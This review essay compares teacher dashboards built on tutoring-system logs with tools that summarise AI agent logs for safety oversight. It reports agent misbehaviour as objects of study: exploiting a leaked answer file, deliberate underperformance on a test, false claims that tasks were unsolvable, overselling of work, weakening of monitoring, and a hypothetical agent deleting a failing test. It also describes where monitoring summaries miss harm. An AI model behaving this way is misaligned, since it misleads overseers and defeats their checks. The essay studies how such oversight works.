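# Do findings on teacher dashboards carry over to overseeing AI agents through their logs?

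## Two ways of reading logs, and the argument from one to the other

An intelligent tutoring system is software that guides a student through a problem step by step and adapts to an estimate of what the student knows. It logs the student's steps, errors and requests for hints. Researchers in learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about learners to improve learning and teaching, turn those logs into displays for the class's teacher. Such a display is called a teacher dashboard, and each figure, label or alert on it is called an indicator.

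Organisations that run AI models now keep similar logs of their models' activity. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Every run leaves an agent log, also called a trace or transcript, which records the messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. Few people have time to read these logs in bulk, so a language model writes log summaries, which are short descriptions of one log or a group of them. The readers are safety teams, who look for harmful or unintended behaviour and try to correct it. Some work for the operator, the organisation that runs the model and is responsible for what it does, and others are outside evaluators.

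Education researchers have a head start of more than a decade in studying whether teachers look at dashboards, what makes them look, and whether pupils learn more as a result. AI safety teams face much the same questions about logs with far less evidence, and they would save a good deal of work if the findings from schools applied to them too.

### A computer lab and a monitoring desk

*Developing a Teacher Dashboard For Use with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, Xhakaj and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea for its dashboard to a middle-school class that was solving equations in a tutoring system named Lynnette. Walking around the computer lab, the teacher saw her pupils make the same error again and again. Lynnette had flagged the error each time and helped the pupils recover, but the teacher decided that they needed more than the correct procedure. She gave a short lesson at the whiteboard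 on why the procedure works and why the error is wrong. One teacher cannot watch every pupil's screen at once, and the researchers hoped a dashboard would make such lessons more frequent and more effective.

In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer desktop. Its staff could not foresee every way this might go wrong, so they ran a large sample of conversations in which Claude was operating a computer through Clio, an in-house tool that groups conversations and describes each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a safety analyst might zoom in on "Writing", notice a large cluster titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (text meant to rank high in search results), and flag it. A few authorised colleagues then read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster and may remove the accounts involved.

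Clio's analysts mostly looked for misuse by people. Docent, a tool made by the research organisation Transluce for searching and summarising agent logs, gives a better example of finding misbehaviour by the agent itself. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, searched the logs of a cybersecurity test for "unintended shortcuts". They found that Claude had solved one task by reading the answer in a configuration file that should not have been visible. With the leak removed, Claude failed the task even after ten tries. Finding this by hand would have been slow, because a test of 100 tasks, each run ten times, produces millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Transluce estimates that a single agent transcript can contain up to hundreds of thousands.

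The teacher and the analyst are both responsible for work they cannot watch in full, and both step in when they notice a pattern. But the teacher in the story had no dashboard. She saw the error by walking around the room, and a dashboard would have added to what she could already see. An analyst cannot watch agents this way. The nearest equivalent is to read a sample of raw logs from start to finish. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several research groups, says researchers are often tempted to rush or skip this step. An analyst who skips it knows the agents only through the summary.

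### The terms side by side

| | In the classroom | In the oversight of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | A student in a tutoring system | An AI agent with tools |
| What the record holds | Steps, errors, hint requests, timing | Messages, tool calls, results, visible reasoning |
| What the reader sees | Indicators on a teacher dashboard | Log summaries, labels and flags |
| Who reads it | The teacher | The safety team |
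| When | During the lesson, or before the next one | During the run, or afterwards |
| What counts as success | The student learns more | People catch and correct more faults |

The row on timing uses distinctions that each side already makes. Aleven and colleagues design for both "on-the-spot" use while the class is working and "next-day" use when the teacher plans a lesson. Dubois and colleagues make a similar distinction for scanners, their term for automated methods of detecting patterns in logs, which can run while the model is working or after it has finished.

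Uptake here means that the intended reader opens a display, understands it and acts on it. Effect means the resulting change in the outcome that matters, whether that is learning or faults caught and corrected. A display can have high uptake but no effect if its readers' actions do not help.

Vendors use "conversational analytics" to mean two different things. In AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens*, a product for call centres, it means analysing recorded customer conversations for sentiment, recurring themes and compliance risks. (The "agents" whose performance the product measures include human staff.) In Google Cloud's *conversational analytics overview*, it means a "chat-with-your-data" feature that answers employees' plain-language questions from company data. The sense relevant to oversight is close to the call-centre one, the bulk analysis of recorded exchanges with an AI system. Docent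 combines both, analysing transcripts in bulk and providing a chat window beside each one where the reader can question a language model about it.

### Where the makers of log tools look for models

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the findings on teacher dashboards carry over to overseeing AI agents, or that they do not. The people who build and study log tools mostly draw on other sources.

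Tamkin and colleagues compare Clio to Google Trends, which shows in aggregate what people search for. For the interface, they draw on research into exploratory search (looking through material without knowing in advance what to look for), sensemaking, and the visualisation of large text collections, including a document-mining tool for investigative journalists. Their long reference list includes nothing from learning analytics. Neither does Meng and colleagues' much shorter list, whose sixteen entries are mainly agent benchmarks and work on the inner workings of models. The one dashboard in that list is for conversational AI. In June 2026, Meng and colleagues' organisation, Transluce, described agent development as "a complex data analysis problem", part quantitative and part qualitative, in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026).

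The research literature on agent logs grew out of the analysis of conventional software logs, which engineers use to find out why a program crashed. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and starts from that earlier work. The journals and conferences it concentrates on cover software engineering, computer systems, AI and security, and none are in education.

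Work on agent logs does have one indirect link to education research. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways an agent's test score can mislead under three headings. Two of them are internal validity (whether the score reflects the ability it is meant to measure) and external validity (whether that ability carries over to real use). Both come from Campbell and Stanley's 1963 text on experimental design, which they first wrote as a chapter for a handbook of research on teaching.

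Other related work comes close to this argument without making it. *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, a workshop at NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, borrows the word "behavior" from the study of human beings and calls for a "missing layer between raw behavioral data and meaningful human oversight". A teacher dashboard is such a layer. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) goes in the opposite direction, from agents to education. It uses nearly 24,000 posts from Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and comment, to develop research questions about how people and AI might work together in education.

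The missing citations are not evidence against transfer. The two literatures even share some vocabulary. *Teacher and Student Facing Learning Analytics*, a 2022 handbook chapter by van Leeuwen, Teasley and Wise, also puts sensemaking first and treats acting on the information as a separate phase that follows. But because the citations are missing, the argument has to be put together from its parts.

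### The argument in four premises

In its plainest form it runs as follows.

1. A safety team can learn as much from log summaries as a teacher can learn from tutoring indicators.
2. What makes teachers use a display would make safety teams use one.
3. Using the display improves the outcome.
4. No difference between the teacher's relation to a student and the operator's relation to a model undoes the first three.

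If all four hold, safety teams can treat the research on dashboards as evidence about their own work. The first three roughly follow the questions Aleven and colleagues asked about the classroom: which data help teachers, how teachers use the data, and whether students learn better when they do. Aleven and colleagues didn't need the fourth because they studied only classrooms.

Premise 1 depends on what a tutoring system's indicators and summaries of agent logs each measure. Lynnette works in a small domain where it can check each step of a solution. A log summary is one language model's description of text that another produced, often on a task that can be done in many acceptable ways. Meng and colleagues reported in 2025 that Docent's summaries often contained false positives. These differences don't refute the premise, because tutoring indicators are partly estimates too. A summary may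 also cover more than an indicator but be less reliable on any one point. In that case, whether the premise's "as much" holds depends on what the reader needs to know.

The next comparison is whether teachers use their dashboards and whether safety teams use what agent logs show. Maier, in *How To Use Teacher Dashboards To Support Learning*, notes cases in which teachers largely ignored the feedback they were shown. Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis has not become standard practice in testing agents because doing it well takes time and money, and because evaluators face too little accountability for skipping it. Premise 2 is a claim about causes, so similar rates of neglect would not establish it. Teachers and analysts could ignore their displays equally often for unrelated reasons, in which case a remedy that worked for one group would not help the other.

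Premise 3 requires both that dashboard use improves learning and that logs and summaries help people catch agents' errors. If dashboards don't improve learning, there is no benefit to carry over, though safety teams would still want to know about the failure. In 2016 Aleven and colleagues could find "almost no empirical work" on how teacher dashboards influence student learning, so the evidence on this is fairly recent.

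Instructors who supervise AI tutors do both kinds of reading at once, because their logs record a student's work as well as a language model's. How they use those logs bears on the first three premises more directly than any comparison between a school and an AI company.

Premise 4 is that the operator's relation to a model does not differ from the teacher's relation to a student in any way that damages the argument. Unlike the other premises, this is something no experiment can confirm, so one can only take the likely differences and ask which premise each would damage. One difference is that a user of Docent can return an agent to a saved point in its run, rewrite what it produced and let it continue, which no teacher can do to a pupil. If anything, this should make it easier for a safety team to act on what it reads. Concealment looks more threatening to the argument. Kirgis and colleagues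 cite a log in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that too good a score would bring a penalty, and that it should therefore answer some physics questions wrongly on purpose. But pupils also game their tutors, for instance by asking for hints until the last one gives the answer away, so part of this difference may be one of degree.

### Findings, design rules and methods

Research on dashboards has produced several kinds of result, and they depend on the four premises to different degrees, so asking whether the research as a whole transfers is too coarse.

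Findings about effects require the most premises to carry over. Suppose that pupils learn more, by some measured amount, when their teacher has a dashboard. A safety team could expect a similar gain in faults caught only if all four premises held. Even then, the size of the gain would be a guess, since it was measured with particular pupils, in a particular subject and on a particular test.

A design rule can carry over with less support. When Aleven and colleagues showed an early version of their dashboard to three school staff, two teachers asked for high-level summaries, such as a list of the students who most needed attention. Further discussion showed that they would probably find such summaries hard to trust unless they could see the raw data or understand how the software had produced them. This suggests that every summary should link to its evidence. Builders of log tools have reached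 the same rule, as far as their references show, without drawing on education research. Clicking on a summary in Docent opens the matching place in the transcript, and Dubois and colleagues advise making a scanner cite the passages it relies on. Their reason is different, because scanners sometimes report content that is not in the log. The rule therefore has separate support in each setting, and would hold even if the finding about pupils' learning turned out not to apply to agents.

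Borrowing research methods requires the least similarity between the two settings. Aleven and colleagues gave five teachers twenty minutes each to prepare a lesson, with the dashboard for some of their classes and without it for others, and tested the pupils before and after. That design doesn't depend on the subjects being children. A safety team could give analysts logs with known faults, provide summaries to half of the analysts, and count the faults found and the false alarms raised. The experiment would be worth running even if premises 1 to 3 were all false for agents, because it is one way to find that out.

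There is room for such work. Dubois and colleagues write that much of what people know about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdote. They close with nine open questions about the scanners and the logs, such as which scoring scale to use, how many examples a validation needs, and how reliability falls as transcripts get longer. None of the questions is about what a person does after reading the result.

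## What a tutoring system's indicators measure

Premise 1 compares log summaries with tutoring indicators, which researchers have been testing for much longer than log summaries. Nearly all the indicators start from the same kind of event, in which a pupil enters one step of a solution and the software marks it right or wrong. Aleven and colleagues listed what a dashboard could derive from such events. Some items are plain counts, such as the rate at which a pupil completes steps or the most frequent errors in a class. Others are judgements, such as that a pupil has mastered a skill, is practising it without improving, or is extracting answers from the hints. Nobody can observe these things directly, so each judgement needs a model, and somebody has to check the model against evidence from outside it.

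### From a step to a skill

Much of the marking scheme comes from cognitive tutors, a family of tutoring systems that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began building in the early 1980s. Experts divide the subject into small if-then rules, each standing for one skill. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) gives an example from algebra: if the goal is to solve for X and the equation has the form aX = b, then divide both sides by a. The first six sections of a course in the programming language Lisp alone required 54 rules, according to *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* (Corbett, Anderson and colleagues, 1994).

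When a pupil enters a step, the software runs the rules that apply at that point and compares their output with the entry. If one matches, the software accepts the entry and credits the pupil with that rule. Otherwise it rejects the entry and counts it against the rule that the step called for. A rejection means only that no rule produced the entry, so a pupil with a sound method that the experts never thought of would get the same mark as a pupil with no idea what to do. In equation solving, the experts can cover nearly every sound method, and Aleven and colleagues report that Lynnette can follow any reasonable sequence of transformations.

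Two scoring conventions then remove detail from the record. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching guide to the standard method, only the first attempt at each item counts, and a request for help usually scores the same as a wrong answer. The resulting record for one pupil and one skill is a string such as right, wrong, right, right. It omits the time the pupil took, any later attempts and any help from a classmate.

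### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Pupils sometimes guess right, and sometimes slip on things they know. They also improve as they practise, so the share of right answers is a poor guide to what a pupil knows now. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates, after each answer, the probability that the pupil has learned the skill. *KT Learning Lab 1* credits the idea to Richard Atkinson and its most thorough treatment to Albert Corbett and John Anderson in a 1995 paper, and describes the method as still the most widely used of its kind at scale. The method assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or does not, and never forgets a skill once learned. It uses four parameters for each skill, which researchers estimate in advance from the records of earlier pupils.

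| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (L₀) | Chance that the pupil knows the skill before practising it in the tutor | 0.3 |
| Learning (T) | Chance that a pupil who does not know the skill learns it at one practice opportunity | 0.2 |
| Slip (S) | Chance that a pupil who knows the skill gets the step wrong | 0.1 |
| Guess (G) | Chance that a pupil who does not know the skill gets the step right | 0.2 |

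Let L be the current estimate, which starts at L₀. After each answer, Bayes' theorem gives a revised estimate, K:

- After a right answer, K = L(1 − S) ÷ (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G).
- After a wrong answer, K = LS ÷ (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)).

Both formulas divide the chance that the pupil knows the skill and gives this answer by the total chance of this answer. A learning step then sets the new L to K + (1 − K)T, because the pupil may have learned the skill from the practice.

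Suppose the pupil's first answer is right. The chance of knowing the skill and answering correctly is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance of not knowing it and guessing correctly is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. So K is 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.73. Suppose the pupil then gets the next step wrong. The chance of knowing the skill but slipping is 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.073, and the chance of not knowing it and failing to guess is 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.216. K drops to 0.25, and the learning step raises it to 0.40.

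After one right and one wrong answer, the estimate for the pupil is higher than at the start only because of the learning steps. Without them, it would be 0.19. Every estimate therefore partly reflects an assumption that pupils learn from practice. With these values, the estimate would settle at about 0.23 even for a pupil who always answered wrongly.

The cognitive tutors treat a skill as mastered when its estimate reaches 0.95. In the example, three right answers in a row from the start would raise the estimate to 0.73, 0.94 and then 0.99, passing that threshold on the third answer.

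### Checking the estimate against a test

The same four parameters give a forecast of the pupil's next answer, which makes the estimate testable. The chance that the next answer is right is L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G, so the pupil whose L is 0.40 has a 48% chance. Multiplying the forecasts for all the steps in an exercise gives the chance of getting the whole exercise right.

Corbett and colleagues describe a study in which 25 university students worked through five sections of the Lisp tutor until the model's estimate for every skill reached 0.95. The students also took three tests without the tutor's help. On average, they got 88%, 81% and 81% of the exercises right. These averages are close to the model's predictions of 94%, 89% and 86%, though all three predictions were too high.

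Predicting differences between students proved harder. The correlations between each student's forecast and actual score were 0.24, 0.36 and 0.66, and only the last was clearly better than chance. The first test was easy, so scores varied little, and with 25 students even 0.66 is an imprecise estimate. On this evidence, a teacher can rely more on the class average than on small differences between two students who have both reached mastery.

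In that study, 56% of the students who worked to mastery reached "A" level (90% correct), compared with 24% of a group who did only the 38 required problems. But the mastery group did 29 extra problems on average, so the comparison is more direct evidence that extra practice helps than that the estimate is accurate.

### Wheel-spinning

A low estimate doesn't show whether a pupil is still learning or is stuck. Researchers call being stuck "wheel-spinning", after a car stuck in snow. Under the best-known definition, from Beck and Gong (2013), pupils are wheel-spinning if they have practised a skill ten times without getting three answers in a row right.

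Kai, Heffernan and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Tree Modeling of Wheel-Spinning and Productive Persistence in Skill Builders*, checked this kind of rule against a later test. They used ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform that can set a single follow-up question some time after a pupil gets three problems in a row right. Of 8,948 cases in which a pupil worked at least ten problems in a set, 2,093 (23%) ended with three in a row and a right answer to the follow-up. An alert that went off for everyone at ten problems would have been wrong in those cases, where the pupil was struggling but learning. The paper also reports that 46.9% of all cases were wheel-spinning under the older definition and 9.1% under its own, but the 46.9% cannot be right for that sample, because only 12% of its cases reached ten problems. Kai and colleagues acknowledge that one follow-up question is a noisy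 test, since a pupil can guess or slip.

They then tried to use behaviour in the first ten problems to distinguish the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their detector scored 0.68, and 0.64 on pupils who were not in its training data. At least 75% of its flags were correct even when it caught every wheel-spinning pupil, but 77% of the cases were wheel-spinning, so flagging every case would have been correct 77% of the time.

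Agreement with human judges can be worse. Kai and colleagues describe an earlier detector that Matsuda and colleagues trained on human coders' judgments of pupils using a geometry tutor. It found most of the pupils the coders considered wheel-spinning, but the coders agreed with only about a quarter of its flags.

Which cases count as wheel-spinning depends heavily on the definition. *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared the three-in-a-row rule with one built on knowledge tracing. The second rule applies once another answer, right or wrong, would hardly change the forecast. It counts the pupil as wheel-spinning if the forecast is still well below its ceiling. In one section of an algebra course, the three-in-a-row rule classed 6.6% of cases as wheel-spinning, while the knowledge-tracing rule classed 24.2%. Across three datasets, only 14% to 42% of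 the cases flagged by at least one rule were flagged by both.

Zhang and colleagues could predict early which cases the alternative rule would label. After four steps, 91% of their best detector's flags were correct, and it flagged 81% of the cases the rule later labeled. But the rule's label is based on a longer stretch of the same string of answers used for the prediction. The high accuracy shows that the software's later label is predictable, which is a much weaker result than predicting test performance.

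These choices affect what the teacher sees. *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes smart glasses that show a symbol above each pupil's head. For the symbol meaning "unproductive struggle", the researchers tried both Beck and Gong's rule and a method from the same family as Zhang and colleagues' alternative, and they adjusted the alert thresholds in response to teachers' comments. Two teachers with the same glasses and class could see the symbol over different pupils if the settings differed.

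### Hint abuse and gaming the system

Gaming the system means getting through exercises by exploiting the software instead of thinking about the material. Two forms are hint abuse, which is clicking through the hints to get the answer from the last one, and systematic guessing.

The log records every hint request, so a count of last hints is exact, but the claim that heavy use does harm needs evidence. *Gaming the System*, a retrospective on this research, credits Aleven and Koedinger with linking hint abuse to learning in 2000, four years before two papers introduced the broader term "gaming the system". Kai and colleagues also found that repeated use of last hints often went with wheel-spinning. These statistical links don't show how often an alert about a particular pupil would be wrong. The pupil may be reading the last hint as a worked example and learning from it.

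Error rates are available for detecting gaming as a whole. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues trained a detector on classroom observers' records of how often each pupil gamed. They separated pupils whose gaming was associated with poor learning from those whose gaming was not. The detector classified each action from features such as its speed and the pupil's past errors on the skill, then added up the results to estimate how much of the time the pupil was gaming.

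Given one pupil who gamed harmfully and one who did not game, the detector correctly identified the harmful gamer 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the other pupil gamed harmlessly, it was correct 96% of the time. Both figures come from the lesson and year group that supplied the training data. With the next year's pupils in the same lesson, the 85% figure fell to 76%.

Detectors did much worse on a lesson they had not been trained on. One trained on a scatterplot lesson scored 92% on that lesson and 55% on a geometry lesson. Another, trained on the geometry lesson, scored 80% there and 53% on scatterplots. Neither score on the unfamiliar lesson was distinguishable from chance, although both lessons came from the same mathematics curriculum and observers had noticed no substantial difference in how pupils gamed them. Baker and colleagues suggest that differences in interface and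 teaching design changed the fine details of the logs, which the detectors relied on. A detector can therefore identify gaming in one lesson and do little better than chance in the next, and nothing on the teacher's screen would show the change.

### Hard cases

Teachers told Holstein and colleagues that the software should allow for what they already knew about their pupils, for instance that a certain girl made slower progress "only because she's so deliberate". Bayesian knowledge tracing ignores time, so working slowly would not lower her mastery estimate. An indicator of steps completed per hour would put her near the bottom of the class, which would be accurate but misleading as a sign of trouble. Her mastery estimate could still fall if she asks for a hint to check her thinking before she answers, because the usual scoring treats the request as an error. In the worked example, that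 would take her estimate from 0.73 to 0.40.

A pupil who needs more practice than others has the opposite problem. The standard parameters are averages over a group, so the learning step adds more progress per exercise than this pupil makes. Corbett and colleagues found in an earlier study that, among students who had all nominally reached mastery, those who had made more errors on the way tended to score lower on the test (a correlation of −0.64). They therefore adjusted the parameters to each student's error rate. The three correlations from the study of 25 students already include that correction.

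The method handles lucky guesses better, though not perfectly. One lucky answer raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.73, and a wrong answer on the next step removes most of that gain. A pupil who has learned nothing would have to guess right three times in a row to appear to have mastered the skill after three steps, which happens once in 125 tries at a guess rate of 0.2. Clicking through the options until one works doesn't help, because only the first attempt counts.

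Deliberate guessing on a large scale does more damage. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, treated gaming as a form of data poisoning (the corruption of the records a model depends on). They found that knowledge tracing models tended to perform worse under it, especially when pupils guessed at random. A pupil who copies from a neighbour can look like an excellent student, since copied answers are usually right. Corbett and colleagues noted in 2000 that high school pupils at adjacent computers help each other, which can teach them something but makes knowledge tracing less valid.

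The hardest case is a skill the experts left out, as Corbett and colleagues found in a lesson on the height of objects thrown into the air. The experts had written a single rule for setting up the quadratic formula. Pupils' error rate fell over the first three problems, as it should when people are learning one skill, then jumped at the fourth. In the first three problems the object started from the ground, so the formula had no constant term. From the fourth problem on, pupils also had to include a constant term, which was a separate skill.

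In each problem of the same lesson, pupils twice had to work out a height from a given time. On the second occasion they could repeat what they had just done. Treating both occasions as one skill gave an estimated learning rate of 0.44 per opportunity. The rate was 0.22 for the occasions when pupils had to recall the method, so the display would have shown them learning about twice as fast as they did.

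Researchers could find these gaps because the missing skills affected the pattern of errors, which knowledge that no step requires does not do. In the Lisp tutor, the model overestimated most for students who were weak on basic facts about the language, which the rules did not cover. When Corbett and Trask added feedback on those facts, students needed about the same number of problems to reach mastery (39 instead of 40), but their average score on the relevant test was 96% instead of 86%, even though both groups had reached the same mastery threshold. The teacher in the Lynnette story may have noticed a similar gap when she stopped the class to explain why a procedure works.

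### When a teacher can trust the figure

The mastery estimate has three strengths. Experts define the set of skills in advance, so an estimate of 0.95 refers to a specific skill, even if they have defined that skill too broadly. Each step has a right answer that the software can recognise, so marking it right or wrong doesn't depend on opinion. Researchers have also compared the estimate with how students later performed without the tutor, and learned that it tends to be too high and which students it overestimates.

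Other indicators on the same screen rest on weaker evidence. Wheel-spinning detectors also start from right and wrong answers, but the definitions conflict on most of the pupils they flag. A gaming detector has no answer key, so it depends on what classroom observers took to be gaming, although Baker and colleagues strengthened theirs by checking which pupils had learned little.

Even for mastery, the tests of validity come from a narrow setting. Corbett and colleagues tested it only with university students using the programming tutor, partly because high-school pupils help each other and partly because the school tests were on paper and had differently structured problems. A school teacher who reads a mastery figure is therefore relying on a check done with university students.

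The tutor's estimates may be better at ranking pupils in an ordinary class than among students who have all passed the 0.95 mastery threshold. At the researchers' main high-school site, pupils mastered every skill in a section only 18% of the time before the tutor moved them on, so their estimates would be more spread out. In an earlier study, described by Corbett and colleagues in 1994, students did a fixed set of exercises without having to reach mastery, and forecasts and test scores correlated at 0.69. Even so, teachers told Holstein and colleagues that a percentage for a skill is hard to act on.

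Baker and colleagues proposed a more local remedy for gaming. A year-long course might need detectors in only a few lessons, each trained on data from its own lesson, provided that pupils who stop gaming in those lessons do not start again in others.

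## What summaries of agent logs measure

A tutoring system marks each of a student's steps right or wrong before anyone builds an indicator from those marks. Most agent logs contain no such marks, so someone has to choose a question before there is anything to count. In Anthropic's Clio, a model answers a general question about every conversation, such as what the user wanted, and the software groups similar answers. Hierarchical summarisation, also from Anthropic, condenses one user's activity into a report. Docent and Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped to build, let an analyst ask a specific question about every log.

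### Clio

Anthropic published Clio in December 2024. It was designed for chats, and its published tests use chats, but later tools apply the same summarise-and-group approach to agent logs. Tamkin and colleagues describe four main steps in Clio.

1. **Extract.** Clio records several features of each conversation. A program counts the turns, and a model writes a sentence on what the user asked for.
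2. **Group.** Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then divides them into clusters, often thousands of them.
3. **Describe.** A model reads a sample of the sentences in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. **Arrange.** A model sorts the clusters under broader headings, and an analyst explores them on a map or a tree.

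Clio has several filters to protect privacy. The models are instructed to leave out private details, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still identifies someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) later questioned how well these filters work. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the size threshold and the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

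Clio's best-known accuracy figure, 94%, comes from a test on invented conversations. The researchers chose 20 broad topics, and Claude wrote 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without knowing the topics. The researchers then gave it the 20 topic names, and it assigned each cluster to the closest one. This placed 94% of conversations under the topic they were written for, compared with 5% for random guessing. The figure measures how well Clio sorts conversations by subject when it has the list of subjects, not whether it would detect that an assistant had done something wrong.

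Accuracy was 84% on a second set of invented conversations, which covered 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the errors partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries by hand, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety software, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests. This is worrying for agent logs, which can be far longer than a chat.

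Three case studies describe how Anthropic used the results. In the first, Clio grouped many accounts' requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. They did the same with a network producing sexually explicit role-play and with accounts reselling access to Claude.

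The second covers periods when Anthropic thought surprises were likely. After the launch of computer use, staff used Clio's results to refine their safety measures and act against some accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, they removed accounts that were mostly producing campaign material.

In the third, Anthropic looked for mistakes in its own safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. Staff compared the classifiers' flags with Claude's ratings of how concerning each conversation was, and examined the clusters where they disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Staff used Claude's ratings as the standard for judging the classifiers. In the 200-conversation check, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings,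 which is good but leaves room for shared mistakes.

All these successes involved behaviour that occurred many times. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Hierarchical summarisation

A request to click a button on a website might be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers, and one interaction is rarely enough to tell which. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic deals with this problem when Claude operates a computer.

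A model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world outcome. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from the same user, fit into one prompt. The model uses them to write a second summary that breaks down the user's activity, assesses possible harms and cites representative interactions. It also assigns a harm level so that staff know which reports to read first. The model is given a list of known harms but is also told to flag others. It caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way, though the list did not explicitly cover them.

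Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries graded "Mostly", which allowed minor deficiencies.

The second-stage summaries are harder to check because they contain broader inferences. A reviewer read the summary first and, if it seemed to show a violation, then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries "highly reliable", but this procedure is much better at exposing false alarms than omissions. If a summary left out the harmful part of a user's activity, the reviewer would have had little reason to read the underlying interactions. Sumers and colleagues present the method as early research with room to improve.

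### Searching and grading with rubrics

Clio groups first, and the analyst asks questions afterwards. In Docent's usual procedure, as Transluce now describes it, a model first applies a rubric (written criteria for a judgement) to one transcript at a time, and a later step groups the answers.

In 2025 Meng and colleagues used an earlier version of Docent to find out why GPT-4o was failing tasks in InterCode, a set of hacking exercises. The agent had succeeded in 68.6% of its attempts. When they had Docent group the reasons the agent got stuck, they saw that many of the tools it tried to use were missing. Installing those tools and turning on network access raised the score to 78%. The agent still never solved eleven of the tasks, and the researchers found by hand that four of these were broken. One required the agent to identify the owner of an internet address, but the owner had changed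 since the answer key was written.

Docent lets users test an explanation directly by editing a log and rerunning the agent from it. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will help with harmful requests, Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after seeing an error message that contained the folder name "benchmark/harmful_tools". Meng and colleagues suspected that the name had revealed the test. When they changed it to "tools" and reran the agent, Claude no longer refused. A summary alone could have suggested that the folder name caused the refusal, but could not have tested this. CHIVE, a 2026 system from Anthropic's fellowship programme, automates a similar procedure by finding unexpected behaviour in real use and testing explanations with edited prompts.

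Inspect Scout applies scanners to thousands of logs in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and calls to unavailable tools. Dubois and colleagues show how to build the refusal scanner. They began with a keyword search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which missed too many refusals. They then defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a language model choose between them.

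On 400 logs that a researcher had labelled, the scanner scored 0.998 on F1, a measure out of 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found. When the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed agents abandoning tasks with the excuse that these were unsolvable, and had to widen their definition of refusal to include this. The F1 score measured only how well the scanner followed the labels, so it could not show whether the categories were complete.

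Rubrics for vaguer behaviour need more work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions for "overselling", where a coding agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. Under its rubric, a language model judge lists the agent's claims and checks the log for evidence of each one. A claim counts as overselling if the evidence contradicts it, or if the agent says it has verified something it never checked. In one example, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. The rubric classes this as mild overselling and a close call.

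In a public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe weakening of monitoring or review. The researchers read flagged cases and had a second model argue against each severe one. Because they mostly checked for false alarms, the true rates could be higher.

### Ten logs

Suppose a company's coding agent completes ten jobs in a day, and the safety team runs the logs through a pipeline like Clio's. For each log, the question is "What task did the agent carry out?"

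| Log | What happened | Summary | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renamed a setting | Updated configuration files | Routine file editing |
| 2 | Corrected spelling in a manual | Edited documentation | Routine file editing |
| 3 | Added a copyright notice | Edited the headers of source files | Routine file editing |
| 4 | Asked to fix a bug that made a test fail, deleted the test | Edited a test file; all tests now pass | Routine file editing |
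| 5 | Changed a version number | Updated a release file | Routine file editing |
| 6 | Moved a function | Reorganised source files | Routine file editing |
| 7 | Traced the cause of a slow page | Investigated a performance problem | Research and diagnosis |
| 8 | Looked up a date format | Consulted technical documentation | Research and diagnosis |
| 9 | Compared two databases | Researched database options | Research and diagnosis |
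| 10 | Found out why a program crashed | Diagnosed a software error | Research and diagnosis |

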